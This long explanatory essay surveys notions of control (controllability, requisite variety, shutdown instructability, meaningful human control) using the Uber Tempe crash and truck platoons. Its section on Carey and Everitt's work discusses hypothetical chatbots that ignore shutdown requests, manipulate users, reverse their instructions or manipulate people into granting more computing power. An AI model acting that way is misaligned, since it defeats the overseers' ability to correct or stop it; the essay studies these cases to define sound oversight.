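Kalman's definition places no limit on the input and requires only that the time be finite. In the equations above, a car can stop within a thousandth of a second if its brakes are strong enough. The definition also doesn't restrict the route to the desired state, so a car that overshoots a crosswalk, hits the person on it and reverses to the stop line has still reached that state.

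Kalman also considered plants with limited inputs. The limit shrinks the set of states from which recovery is possible, but only if the plant tends to run away when left alone. Åström and Murray say that the Wright brothers' first aircraft, for example, was unstable and that its pilot had to correct it continuously, so he presumably could not have recovered from a large enough upset. The car in the equations has no such tendency. It remains completely controllable however weak its brakes are, although with weaker brakes it needs more time and distance to stop.

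Whether a car hits someone standing in the road depends on time and distance. Suppose a car is travelling at 19.2 m/s (43 mph), its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and its brakes then slow it by 7 m/s every second. The reaction time and braking rate are assumptions.

distance covered while reacting = 19.2 × 1.5 = 28.8 m

distance covered while braking = 19.2² ÷ (2 × 7) = 26.3 m

The car needs 55.1 m to stop, a distance it would cover in about 2.9 seconds at its original speed. The driver must therefore start to react about 2.9 seconds before the car would otherwise hit something.

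| Driver starts to react | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds before | No impact; the car stops with about 22 m to spare |
| 2.9 seconds before | No impact; the car only just stops |
| 2.5 seconds before | 22 mph |
| 2 seconds before | 34 mph |
| 1.5 seconds before or later | 43 mph |

The car passes the rank test in every row. (Some collisions don't require a full stop, since the driver can swerve, or a pedestrian may step clear if the car arrives a little later.)

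Software that brakes instantly has more time. At the same assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², which almost equals Uber's cap of 0.71 g, its last chance to stop comes 19.2 ÷ (2 × 7), or about 1.4 seconds, before impact. The software registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so at 43 mph it could no longer have stopped within the cap. At the 0.92 g that the police measured, the last chance comes about 1.1 seconds before impact, so immediate full braking would just have been enough, ignoring the time that brakes take to build up force. On these figures, the car's brakes were barely adequate, but the cap and the delay made stopping impossible.

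Calculations like these supply the result and the deadline that the ability definition lacks.

### Observability

A controller also needs the plant's state, but it can usually measure only part of it. A plant is observable if its state can be worked out from its measured outputs over some period. For the car, measuring position is enough, because two positions a second apart also give the speed. Measuring only speed is not enough, because a passenger who watches the speedometer for an hour can calculate how far the car has gone but not where it started.

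Position and speed here refer to pedestrians as well as cars. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's previous locations, which it could have used to estimate how fast she was crossing the road.

Gilbert points out that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can detect from the available outputs. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part that is both controllable and observable, so experiments from outside can't reveal the rest. This matters to anyone supervising a self-driving car. If a driver can see only how the car moves, a car that has detected a pedestrian 100 m ahead and one that hasn't may look identical until the first begins to brake. By then the driver of the second may have little of the 2.9 seconds left.

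A system can be observable even when nobody is looking at it. In Tempe, the road was visible through the windscreen the whole time, just as the brake was within reach.

### Requisite variety

A controller with perfect information may still have too few possible actions. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated this as a law, "only variety can destroy variety", in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where variety means the number of distinct possibilities.

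Suppose that any of eight disturbances may strike a system, and that under any one response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. A controller with two responses must use one of them for at least four of the disturbances, and those four lead to four different outcomes. So at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 outcomes remain possible, however the controller chooses. To guarantee a single outcome, it would need at least eight responses.

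The law depends heavily on the assumption about the disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. Similarly, one response, stopping the car, deals with a pedestrian, a deer and a fallen tree. Before anyone can apply the law to a road, they have to decide which situations need different responses, and there is no formula for deciding this.

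The difficulty grows with the size of the system. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls attempts to apply the law to institutions or whole nations "more art than science". That seems fair where nobody has counted the disturbances or the responses. The law then implies little more than that an organisation needs enough capacity to cope.

### Setting goals and getting them

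Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, extend these ideas from machines to people. They complain that even writers who discuss losing control of AI at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, and its achievement must not be a foregone conclusion. Wanting the sun to rise is therefore not control, since it will rise anyway. Winning a lottery once doesn't count either, because an honest player can't win reliably.

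Whoever sets the goals, whether a person, a company or a country, uses some system to achieve them. Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control:

- The person or group can keep setting goals, and can change or abandon those that fail or no longer serve a purpose.
- The system has a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- The system has requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counteract disturbances.
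- The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole.

For the third requirement, they count only what a system will do, not what it can do. Uber's cap on braking illustrates the difference.

Whether someone is in control depends on the goal and on who holds it. For example, Uber may have controlled whether its cars completed their test routes without controlling whether they hit anyone. Specifying the goal and its holder clears up much of the confusion about control. But Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and the people who set the goals, so a company and a regulator with different standards of reliability can apply the definition to the same fleet and disagree.

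Their boldest claim is that people can keep control of what they care about without controlling AI systems. They compare this to a delivery company, which uses routes, rules and bonuses to get its parcels delivered without steering the trucks itself. They also claim that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when courts are swamped with fake evidence generated by AI. This second claim is convincing, because a court that can't examine all the evidence before it can't reliably reach correct verdicts, whether or not any AI was directed at that result.

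The original claim is harder to assess. Someone who types an address into a driverless taxi and reliably arrives there controls where she ends up, even if she can't steer or brake. Most people would accept that, as they do for trains. But the taxi must keep taking passengers where they ask. The fourth requirement is that its goals remain aligned with theirs, and if the taxi's goals drift, someone has to notice and then correct it or use something else. The delivery company can do this, because it can dismiss a driver. Chin and colleagues write in a single sentence that their framework doesn't require humans to have control over AI systems and that humanity might lack "direct control". Their examples support only the second, weaker statement.

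An AI system could reliably give people what they asked for even if nobody could correct or replace it. Those people would be in a similar position to a child whose indulgent parents give her whatever she chooses for dinner every night. She meets the definition for that goal, but only because her parents go along with it. Chin and colleagues could reply that she isn't in control more generally, since she would fail to achieve some other goals if she set them. I think this reply is correct about the child, but it has a drawback.

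Under this definition, control depends on whether the weaker party can change its mind and still get its way, even when the stronger party would prefer otherwise. People could, to that extent, control an AI system that allowed this.

A looser passage in the paper has the opposite problem. Under it, anyone who sets only plausible goals and uses systems that can reliably achieve them is in control. A prisoner who has learned to want only what the guards permit would therefore count as being in control. Chin and colleagues take a better view elsewhere, where they count losing the ability to set goals in some area of life as a loss of control.

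### Control through shutdown

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) turn the change of mind into a formal test. They study an AI system that a human may ask to shut down, such as a future chatbot trained to maximise the time someone spends talking to it. The chatbot can influence whether the user asks it to stop, and it can ignore the request, for instance by opening a new chat window.

Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 that the system and any helpers it has created shut down, and U the value of the result to the human, with zero as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt define three properties:

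- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, it is certain to happen. The "do" means that this must hold even if one imagines the request being made in a situation where the human would not normally make it.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, continuing has a lower expected U than shutting down.
- **Caution:** the expected U of shutting down is at least zero. This stops the system from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to turn it off.

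A system has shutdown instructability if it is obedient, is cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Its expected value to the human is then provably at least zero. A vigilant human asks the system to stop whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient system does so. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does no worse on average than if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero.

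Their alternative, shutdown alignment, requires the system to shut down whenever continuing would be worse, whether or not anyone asks. Combined with caution, this gives the same guarantee of benefit with less supervision. But it permits a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really values, and does the reverse of what the user says. Reversing the instructions produces the right result if the manipulation always makes them wrong.

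Most people would hesitate to say that this user is in control, and a third property, non-obstruction, explains why. A system has this property if a user whose values and behaviour changed would still do at least as well as if the system had shut down. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot that reverses instructions would yield a value of −1, while shutting down would yield 0. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is non-obstructive under all changes that leave the human vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The indulged child's arrangement fails this test if her parents would refuse her next wish.

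The guarantees depend on demanding assumptions. The human must be certain to be vigilant, and both vigilance and caution are defined by what is truly good for the human. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that pursues a task subject to their three conditions, but they admit that anyone who could state the human's true values precisely enough to run it could instead tell the system to maximise those values. Three earlier algorithms they analyse produce instructability only under strong assumptions. Carey and Everitt's definition also permits some manipulation. For example, a system could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while it cured cancer, as long as the total effect was good enough that a vigilant human would let it continue.

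The definition of obedience doesn't refer to values, but someone still has to specify what counts as shutting down. Carey and Everitt note that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous. Stopping a car's software at 43 mph may be dangerous too, because the car keeps moving. A safe shutdown would bring the car to rest somewhere sensible, which takes time, distance and working control.

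Obedience was hardly an issue in Tempe, since turning the wheel disengaged the software. Whether Vasquez was vigilant depends on what counts as the information available to her, which the mathematics doesn't specify. If it was what she was actually looking at, together with 19 uneventful minutes, then continuing may have seemed fine, and the definition could count her as vigilant. If it included everything she would have seen by looking up, she wasn't vigilant.

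### Whose goals, and whose failure?

U is the value to whoever can request shutdown. Herzberg could not request it, so her survival counts only to the extent that Vasquez or Uber cared about it. Other notions in this section have a similar gap. A thermostat works equally well no matter who set the dial, and Kalman fixes the desired state at zero for convenience. A weapon that reliably hits what its operator selects is under excellent control by Chin and colleagues' definition, relative to the operator's goal. Carey and Everitt recognise part of the problem. They say that designers must sometimes restrict users who make harmful requests, and that control by some democratic process might be better, though it could also produce inappropriate requests.

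Engineering is more helpful for finding where a failure occurred than for deciding who should answer for it. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, and on the assumptions above it was by then too late for her to brake at all. That doesn't settle whether she should have been watching two seconds earlier, or whether Uber should have relied on one person to watch for so long. Van de Poel observes that engineers' concepts of control serve purposes such as distinguishing controllable systems from uncontrollable ones, whereas in debates about self-driving cars "control" is also supposed to help assign responsibility. Assigning responsibility requires knowing what each person owed to the others on the road, which engineers can't learn by measuring the car.

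## What is meaningful human control, and does it do better?

Meaningful human control is meant to provide the link between control and responsibility that the engineering notions lack. Article 36, a British campaign group, put the phrase forward in 2013 in a campaign about weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) restate the group's principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. Article 36 held that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have enough control. The phrase caught on among diplomats and scholars before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered one and tried to state it as requirements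 that engineers could design for.

They begin by rejecting two simpler ideas. One is that it's enough to have a human "in the loop", meaning someone who is present and can influence the process. That person may be unable to influence the part that matters most morally. Vasquez could brake, but she couldn't change the rule that made the software wait one second. The person may also lack the information or options to do anything useful, like an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on.

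The other idea is that people have control if their intentional actions make a substantial causal contribution to the result. But someone can do this without understanding what the machine can do, or without being psychologically able to respond well in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a law that simply names somebody as responsible for a weapon may be unfair and hard to enforce.

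### Control without alternatives

Their theory builds on *Responsibility and Control* (1998), in which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. In one of their examples, Sally is driving a car with dual controls beside an instructor. She wants to turn right and steers the car round the corner herself. The instructor is content to let her, but he would have taken over and turned the car right if she had tried to go any other way. Sally has guidance control because she guides the car, but she lacks regulative control, which also requires the power to make it go somewhere else.

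Philosophers call such examples Frankfurt cases, after Harry Frankfurt, who also devised the coasting driver example. In 1969 he used a case like this to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose Sally turns right to drive through a puddle and soak a pedestrian. She seems blameworthy, even though the car would have gone through the puddle whatever she did. Some philosophers reply that she had an alternative, since she could at least have tried to turn left. Fischer thinks such a slight alternative can't be what makes her responsible.

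If he is right, responsibility doesn't require the ability to make things go differently, and a definition of control that requires this ability is too strict. But Sally's case doesn't apply directly to Tempe, where the software was steering and Vasquez, like the instructor, could redirect the car but wasn't guiding it. Software can't be blamed as Sally can, so applying guidance control to a self-driving car first requires finding a person who guides it.

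### From a person's mind to a machine

Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions for guidance control. Both concern the "mechanism", the process that leads a person to act.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a wide enough range of situations, it must lead the person to recognise strong reasons for or against an action, and it must be able to make the person act on them. A mechanism fails this condition if, for example, severe agoraphobia leaves someone unable to go out and help an injured stranger in the street, even though they recognise the reasons to do so.

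The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may hold them to account for the effects. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew what kind of procedure she was using. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that someone else put there.

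Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then take the decisive step of counting a machine as part of a mechanism. Some philosophers of mind argue that a person's thinking can extend beyond the brain into tools. Similarly, an autonomous weapon or car could be part of the process through which people act. This is easiest to accept when one person uses one tool. A self-driving car has many designers, managers and users, whose reasons may conflict, so it's much less clear whose mechanism it belongs to.

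They restate responsiveness to reasons using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. You leave to make coffee, come back, see Federer serving at match point and switch off the television, sure that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the match point you saw was from a recording of last year's final. Play resumes and Federer does win. Your belief is true and well grounded, but you don't know that he won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. For Nozick, a belief is knowledge only if it would change with the facts, which he calls tracking.

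A weapon that checks for children near a target must therefore pass two tests:

- If no children were present, the system would not register any.
- If children were present, the system would register them.

A system gives false alarms if it fails the first test and misses things if it fails the second. Designers often have to accept more of one error to reduce the other, as Uber's engineers did with their one-second delay.

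A system can do well in tests and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The system must track both the facts and the moral reasons of the people behind it, so that if a commander had good reason to change the plan, the system would change its behaviour.

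The second condition, ownership, becomes tracing. Philosophers already use this word for cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of the crash, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people. Pilots normally defer to a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot who could have checked the system beforehand and didn't may be responsible if it later leaves him no way to avoid a collision. If he did all he could, the responsibility may trace back to the designers or others who failed in their duties.

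The two conditions, slightly shortened, are:

- **Tracking:** the system is demonstrably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, which also requires it to respond to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person is in a position to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects.

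Neither condition mentions steering or braking. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree. On their account, the human may be far away and may have acted much earlier. But they doubt that commanders can currently meet the tracing condition. For instance, a general would have to judge whether a weapon could comply with the laws of war in a particular place and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

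Their account is clearly better than operational control on this point. It explains how a demolition crew can control an explosion that nobody can stop, and how Uber's engineers could have had some control over a car they weren't in. It also explains why Vasquez's ability to reach the brake wasn't enough.

### Who has to feel responsible?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which, they conclude, nobody meets the tracing condition and there is a responsibility gap. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

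This doesn't fit their definition, which only requires someone to be in a position to understand that others may react to them. The programmers could surely have understood that. The definition as written is also fairer, because if control depended on feeling responsible, a company could lose control of its machines by encouraging its engineers to feel no responsibility for them, and then use its lack of control as an excuse.

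The stricter reading has some merit, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and people who feel responsible are more likely to act. A safety regulator might therefore want to know whether engineers accept responsibility, while a court should ask only whether they could have understood that they were responsible.

The definition may also be circular. If moral reactions such as blame are legitimate only towards people who are responsible, and responsibility requires control, then a court would have to decide who was responsible before it could establish who had control. A possible solution is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's claim that control depends partly on a person's position in a recognised system of duties. A court could first ask what duties a job carried, and then whether the person holding it was able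 to understand them. This avoids the circularity, but it makes control depend on who assigns the duties, and a company could assign nearly all of them to its safety drivers.

### Three crashes

Calvert and colleagues apply both conditions to the Tempe crash and the two Tesla crashes in Florida and California, treating the car and its driver as one system. For tracking, they ask whether that system acted on some human's reasons. A car about to hit something should brake or swerve, and none of the three did so appropriately. They conclude that none of the cars was under meaningful human control.

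For tracing, Calvert and colleagues look for a person who both understands the car and accepts their own moral responsibility. The drivers could be expected to know that others might blame them for an accident, but they fail the first requirement. Calvert and colleagues take understanding a car to include knowing how to use it properly, and they cite research showing that people can't be relied on to stay alert while a machine drives. The manufacturers meet the first requirement, because they had stated that their cars couldn't handle every situation, but they seemed not to accept their own moral responsibility. Many companies, Calvert and colleagues write, had used disclaimers as a shield. Since nobody meets both requirements, there is a gap in control.

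The verdict on the manufacturers depends on a stricter reading of the tracing condition. If people only need to be in a position to understand their responsibility, a disclaimer hardly shows a failure, because a company that writes one evidently knows it might be blamed. On that reading, people at Uber probably met the condition, and the case for a gap is much weaker.

Some of the facts are also doubtful, because Calvert and colleagues had to rely on preliminary reports and press coverage. They write that Uber's software categorised Herzberg as an anomaly and ignored her, but the NTSB's final report shows that it tracked her throughout. In one place they attribute the Florida crash to an impaired sensor, and in another they say the system was working as designed. Their summary table lists the tracking condition as failed for the driver, but their text allows that the systems "might in some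 sense" have satisfied it for the driver.

### What one crash can show

A larger problem is that tracking is a disposition, which concerns how a system would respond across many situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking can be imperfect as long as it meets a reasonable threshold, so a system can fail once and still count as tracking.

Suppose a car responds correctly in 999 of every 1,000 emergencies, and that this is good enough. Over 5,000 emergencies, the chance that it fails at least once is

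1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

so a crash is almost certain even though the car meets the standard. A car that responds correctly only half the time will also crash. An investigator who begins with a crash has selected a failure, and the fact that the car failed on that occasion can't show which kind of car it was. Calvert and colleagues themselves remark that an accident need not indicate a loss of control.

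The cause of a crash is better evidence. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's previous locations whenever it reclassified her, and it couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Other hard-to-classify pedestrians crossing there would have faced the same danger. This suggests a failure across a whole class of cases, as a claim about a disposition requires. Simulations that vary the case, like Volvo's 20 versions of Herzberg's path, provide the same kind of evidence. So Calvert and colleagues are probably right that tracking was absent in Tempe, but the lack of braking on one evening doesn't establish it. Their conclusion about the California crash has much less support, since they could name only a possible cause, unclear road markings.

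Someone also has to set the threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say it depends on the context, and that a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to a person's distress than one in a shop. That seems right, but two people who choose different thresholds for a car can reach opposite verdicts from the same test results, as they could with Shepherd's measure of control.

### Which reasons come first?

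In one respect, the car in Tempe did respond to human reasons. Uber's engineers had a reason to delay emergency braking, and the software delayed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can satisfy tracking by responding to bad reasons. They describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to gain a military advantage. The weapon does what she wants, so they count it as meeting both conditions, and she is plainly culpable. But Uber's engineers presumably also wanted their car not to kill anyone. An account of tracking needs to specify which of their reasons the car should have followed.

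Mecacci and Santoni De Sio propose ordering reasons by how closely they relate to the system's behaviour. Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes their example of a car that steers right. Its driver intends to leave the highway because she plans to go home, because she wants to go to bed early, because she wants to do well in her job. The intention to steer right is a proximal reason, and the goal of doing well at work is a distal one. Proximal reasons are often simpler and closer in time to the action. The ordering also includes other people's reasons, including those that a society expresses in its laws.

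Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reports the simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni De Sio suggest for an automated car:

1. Set aside any proximal reason that a more distal reason opposes.
2. Among the reasons that remain, act on the most proximal.

In Mecacci and Santoni De Sio's example, Lucy is on her way home and wants to drive manually, so the car lets her. A few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction. Her wish to drive now conflicts with a more distal reason, safety, and the car takes over again. Under the operating definition, Lucy loses control at that moment. On their account, the car is still responding to human reasons, so it can remain under meaningful human control.

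The rule works for Lucy because Mecacci and Santoni De Sio treat safety as a more distal reason than her wish to drive. But a more distal reason isn't always more important. Lucy's plan to be home by six is more distal than her intention to stop for a pedestrian, and if those were the only two reasons on the scale, the car would not stop under the rule. Making everyone's safety more distal than anyone's plans would fix this, but the order would then depend on a judgment about what matters most rather than on how close each reason is to the car's behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni De Sio partly concede this when they say that reasonable people may disagree on the normative question of which reasons a system should track.

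### What people want and what they have reason to do

Writers on tracking often use "reasons" loosely to include intentions, plans and values. Veluwenkamp argues that this hides an ambiguity between motivating reasons, which are states of mind that lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason, but if it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it.

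The difference matters more in traffic. A driver who hasn't seen a cyclist may intend to change lanes even though she has good reason not to, and a car that tracks her intention will hit the cyclist.

Veluwenkamp concludes that systems should track normative reasons, because the theory gets its plausibility from accounts of individual responsibility that use them. Fischer and Ravizza want to explain why, for instance, an addict with irresistible desires lacks control. The addict has many motivating reasons, including a strong desire for the drug, but he can't respond to his normative reasons, such as the fact that his life would go better if he stopped.

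Kozlovski objects that a machine which tracks only normative reasons could be intolerable. For example, a gambling addict might tell his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has excellent reasons not to go, so the car could refuse to take him. One answer is to restrict the reasons the car tracks to those about how to drive, and let the passenger choose the destination. Another is that people's right to run their own lives is itself a normative reason, and usually a strong one. Either answer can justify taking him to the casino, but designers would still have to decide when a passenger's instructions are bad enough to refuse.

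I think a more serious difficulty with the normative reading is that it leaves little for humans to do. A child in the road is a reason to brake whether or not anyone wants the car to brake. A car that responded perfectly to all such facts but ignored every instruction would satisfy tracking on this reading. It could also satisfy tracing if one of its engineers understood it and knew that people might blame her. It might be an excellent car, but it would be odd to say that it was under human control.

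Veluwenkamp draws a different consequence, which is that tracking can't identify who is responsible if classical utilitarians are right about reasons. Supporters of the theory hold that the responsible people are those whose reasons the system follows. This works only if different people have different reasons. My reason to visit a woman because she is my mother is agent-relative, since it doesn't apply to people who aren't her children. But classical utilitarians believe that everyone has reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. On their view all reasons are agent-neutral, so any reason for the operator is equally a reason for the designer, and tracking can't pick out one of them.

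The designer and the operator still have different things to do, as a utilitarian might reply, because the designer can rewrite the software and the operator can brake. But tracking is about what the car should do, and both have the same reasons to want it to stop.

Veluwenkamp offers three responses to this problem. Supporters could reject agent-neutral theories, though many people hold them. They could track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then the theory would lose the support it gets from accounts of individual responsibility. Or they could keep tracking only as a standard for good behaviour by machines, and use tracing alone to assign responsibility to particular people. He thinks this last option is the most plausible, although it means giving up an idea he finds attractive, that people can be responsible for what a machine does because it acts on their reasons.

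### When reasons don't settle the matter

Even if everyone agreed which reasons count, the reasons might not favour a single option. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. It may be that neither career is better, but that doesn't make them equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and often it wouldn't.

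A machine can't rank such options by adding up scores, because there may be no common unit for the scores. Kozlovski's example is an officer who must decide how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages, with justice, deterrence and reconciliation all at stake. Designers could assign a number to each consideration and have a computer calculate the best response, but he thinks it would be absurd to trust the answer. He has the same objection to the ordering by closeness, at least if it requires a numerical value for every reason.

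The problem affects tracing as well. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient over another when the reasons don't favour either. A doctor who follows the recommendation ought to be able to explain it. If she can say only that the chosen patient was younger, she hasn't answered the other patient's family, who can point to reasons for choosing their relative.

This matters little for a car about to hit someone, since the reasons strongly favour braking. For harder choices, one could weaken the tracking condition so that a system need only avoid the options that the reasons rule out. The organ program would pass if both patients were acceptable choices. But the weaker condition doesn't distinguish between a program that picks the patient and one that leaves the choice to the doctor, since both respond to the reasons equally well. Many people would say that only the doctor's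 choice was under human control. Kozlovski mentions a view of the philosopher Ruth Chang that helps to explain why. Chang thinks that when reasons don't settle a choice, people can commit themselves to one option and so shape their own lives. A machine that makes the choice takes away that opportunity, even if it never chooses badly.

### Other readings of the phrase

"Meaningful human control" can mean several things besides tracking and tracing. "Meaningful" could describe the person, since someone with no medical training can't usefully supervise a program that reads X-rays. It could describe the control, which may be ineffective if the person has no time to act. Or it could describe the decisions, if the concern is that people should keep certain choices for themselves. "Human" might likewise refer to the operator, the designer, the government, or the people whom the machine affects.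 For example, a cyclist who catches a driver's eye has some control over whether the driver pulls out, and loses it when software is driving.

A defender can fairly reply that any theory has to choose a meaning, and that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven at least state theirs. But a car could meet both of their conditions without giving the cyclist any way to tell whether it has detected her. Its manufacturer therefore couldn't claim that the car was under human control in every sense that people care about.

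### The informed stranger

A retired engineer lives on the route of a delivery robot. She has studied the model in detail and agrees completely with the company about how it should behave. The robot does everything she would want it to do, but she plainly doesn't control it. Can the theory of meaningful human control explain why she doesn't?

The motivating reading can exclude her. If she changed her mind, the robot would carry on as before, so it doesn't track her reasons. It matches them by coincidence, as your belief about Federer matched the result. The normative reading can't exclude her in this way. If pedestrians' safety is a reason for the robot to slow down, she has as much reason as anyone to want it to slow down, and the robot does respond to that reason.

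Tracing excludes her on either reading, because she didn't design the robot and doesn't interact with it if she only watches it go by. But suppose the company hires her as the robot's "responsible person" without giving her any way to change or stop it. She now has a role in its use, understands what it can do and knows that people may blame her. She appears to meet both conditions, even though she has no control over the robot.

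Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that they call each condition necessary but don't claim that the two together are sufficient. That answers the counterexample, but a regulator who has to approve a machine needs to know that it is under meaningful human control, and necessary conditions alone can only show that it isn't.

Later statements of tracing come closer to requiring that the person be able to affect the system. Veluwenkamp's version requires the person to have the right cognitive and physical capacities for the role. Kozlovski's also requires that it be technically feasible for the person to act on their responsibility. The hired engineer fails both versions because she can't do anything to the robot, and that seems the right result. Meaningful human control therefore needs something like the ability that its defenders had found insufficient, although the person may exercise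 that ability long before the robot sets out.

### Requirements for designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to turn the two conditions into four properties a design team could work towards. They use "human-AI system" to mean the software together with the people who interact with it. The table applies the four properties to Tempe.

| Property | How it applies to Tempe |
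|---|---|
| The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which states where it can work and where it ought to, and stays within it | People regularly crossed Uber's test routes away from crosswalks, which the software could not anticipate |
| The humans and the software have compatible representations of the situation and of each other | No alert sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact, although the software had been reclassifying Herzberg for about four seconds |
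| A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system | Vasquez alone faced charges, but she had no authority over the braking rules |
| Explicit links connect the software's actions to those of people aware of their moral responsibility | The delay came from a decision by Uber's engineers, which an investigator could trace if the company kept records of who approved it |

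The first property adds a moral limit to a technical one. Engineers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want them to specify where it ought to drive as well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had similarly suggested that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself.

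These properties are useful as questions in a design review, but they aren't yet measurements. To check the third property, for example, someone would still have to decide how much responsibility is proportionate to a given amount of authority. The properties came from brainstorming among researchers, who illustrated them with two imagined cases, an automated car and a hiring program.

Other proposals are more specific. Calvert (2025) surveys several in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* and complains that they have diverged. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish three policies: people can confine a weapon to set limits, keep every critical decision for themselves, or supervise it constantly and intervene when necessary. They propose choosing between forms of human control by if-then rules that depend on the mission, the place and how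 the weapon works. An inspector could check whether an operator had followed such a rule, but would need other evidence that supervision works where the rule prescribes it.

Calvert describes a method he and colleagues developed for scoring how well automated driving systems meet the tracing condition. It divides a driving system into components, including the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, and evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Such a score could show, before a crash, that a safety driver is expected to do more than she can. But it covers only tracing, so a car that often fails to brake for pedestrians could still score well because its engineers thoroughly understand it, including this fault. Calvert does not claim that cars with higher scores hit fewer people. Testing that would require comparing the scores with how the cars and their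 drivers perform on the road.

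## Can people control a system they no longer supervise?

Under the tracking and tracing conditions, a person can control a machine that she isn't watching and can't stop. Anyone who accepts this has to explain how that person's control reaches the machine. It may pass through other machines, as when one driver controls a line of trucks. It may also come from decisions she made before the machine set off, such as where it may go and when it must stop.

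### Driving someone else's truck

In a truck platoon, trucks follow one another very closely, which reduces air resistance and saves fuel. The first truck transmits its speed and acceleration to the others, and their software matches them almost at once. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018), in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, say that the lead truck has "indirect operational control" of those behind, because its actions move them predictably. The lead driver therefore moves trucks with other people at the wheel.

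Those other drivers can do little in an emergency. Their trucks follow 0.3 seconds behind the truck ahead, less than 7 metres at 80 km/h, so it blocks nearly all of their view. Nobody can react to a sudden danger in 0.3 seconds. Research that Calvert and colleagues cite suggests that drivers may need up to 20 seconds to regain a good grasp of the traffic around them.

A wrong turning leaves drivers more time to intervene. Calvert and colleagues imagine John leading a platoon to the port of Rotterdam. He dislikes the signposted exit and decides to take the next one, but tells nobody. Some of the drivers behind notice, grab the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The rest follow John and are stranded in a provincial town. Their boss, Mr Bos, is in effect using the ability definition of operational control when he fires everyone who arrives late because each of them could have turned the wheel.

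Calvert and colleagues conclude that only John was in meaningful control. The platoon carried out his plan, but the other trucks could not respond to their own drivers' plan to reach the port unless those drivers noticed the mistake and steered. On this view, even the drivers who took the correct exit were "lucky".

This seems too harsh, because the steering worked for everyone who tried it. A driver who would notice most wrong turns has a good deal of control over her route, though less than if the truck had her destination stored. John had less control than the verdict suggests. He controlled the platoon's route but not whether it arrived, and he failed to deliver the cargo as he intended. Mr Bos was right that his drivers could have steered, but he ignored how hard the platoon made it for them to see that they should.

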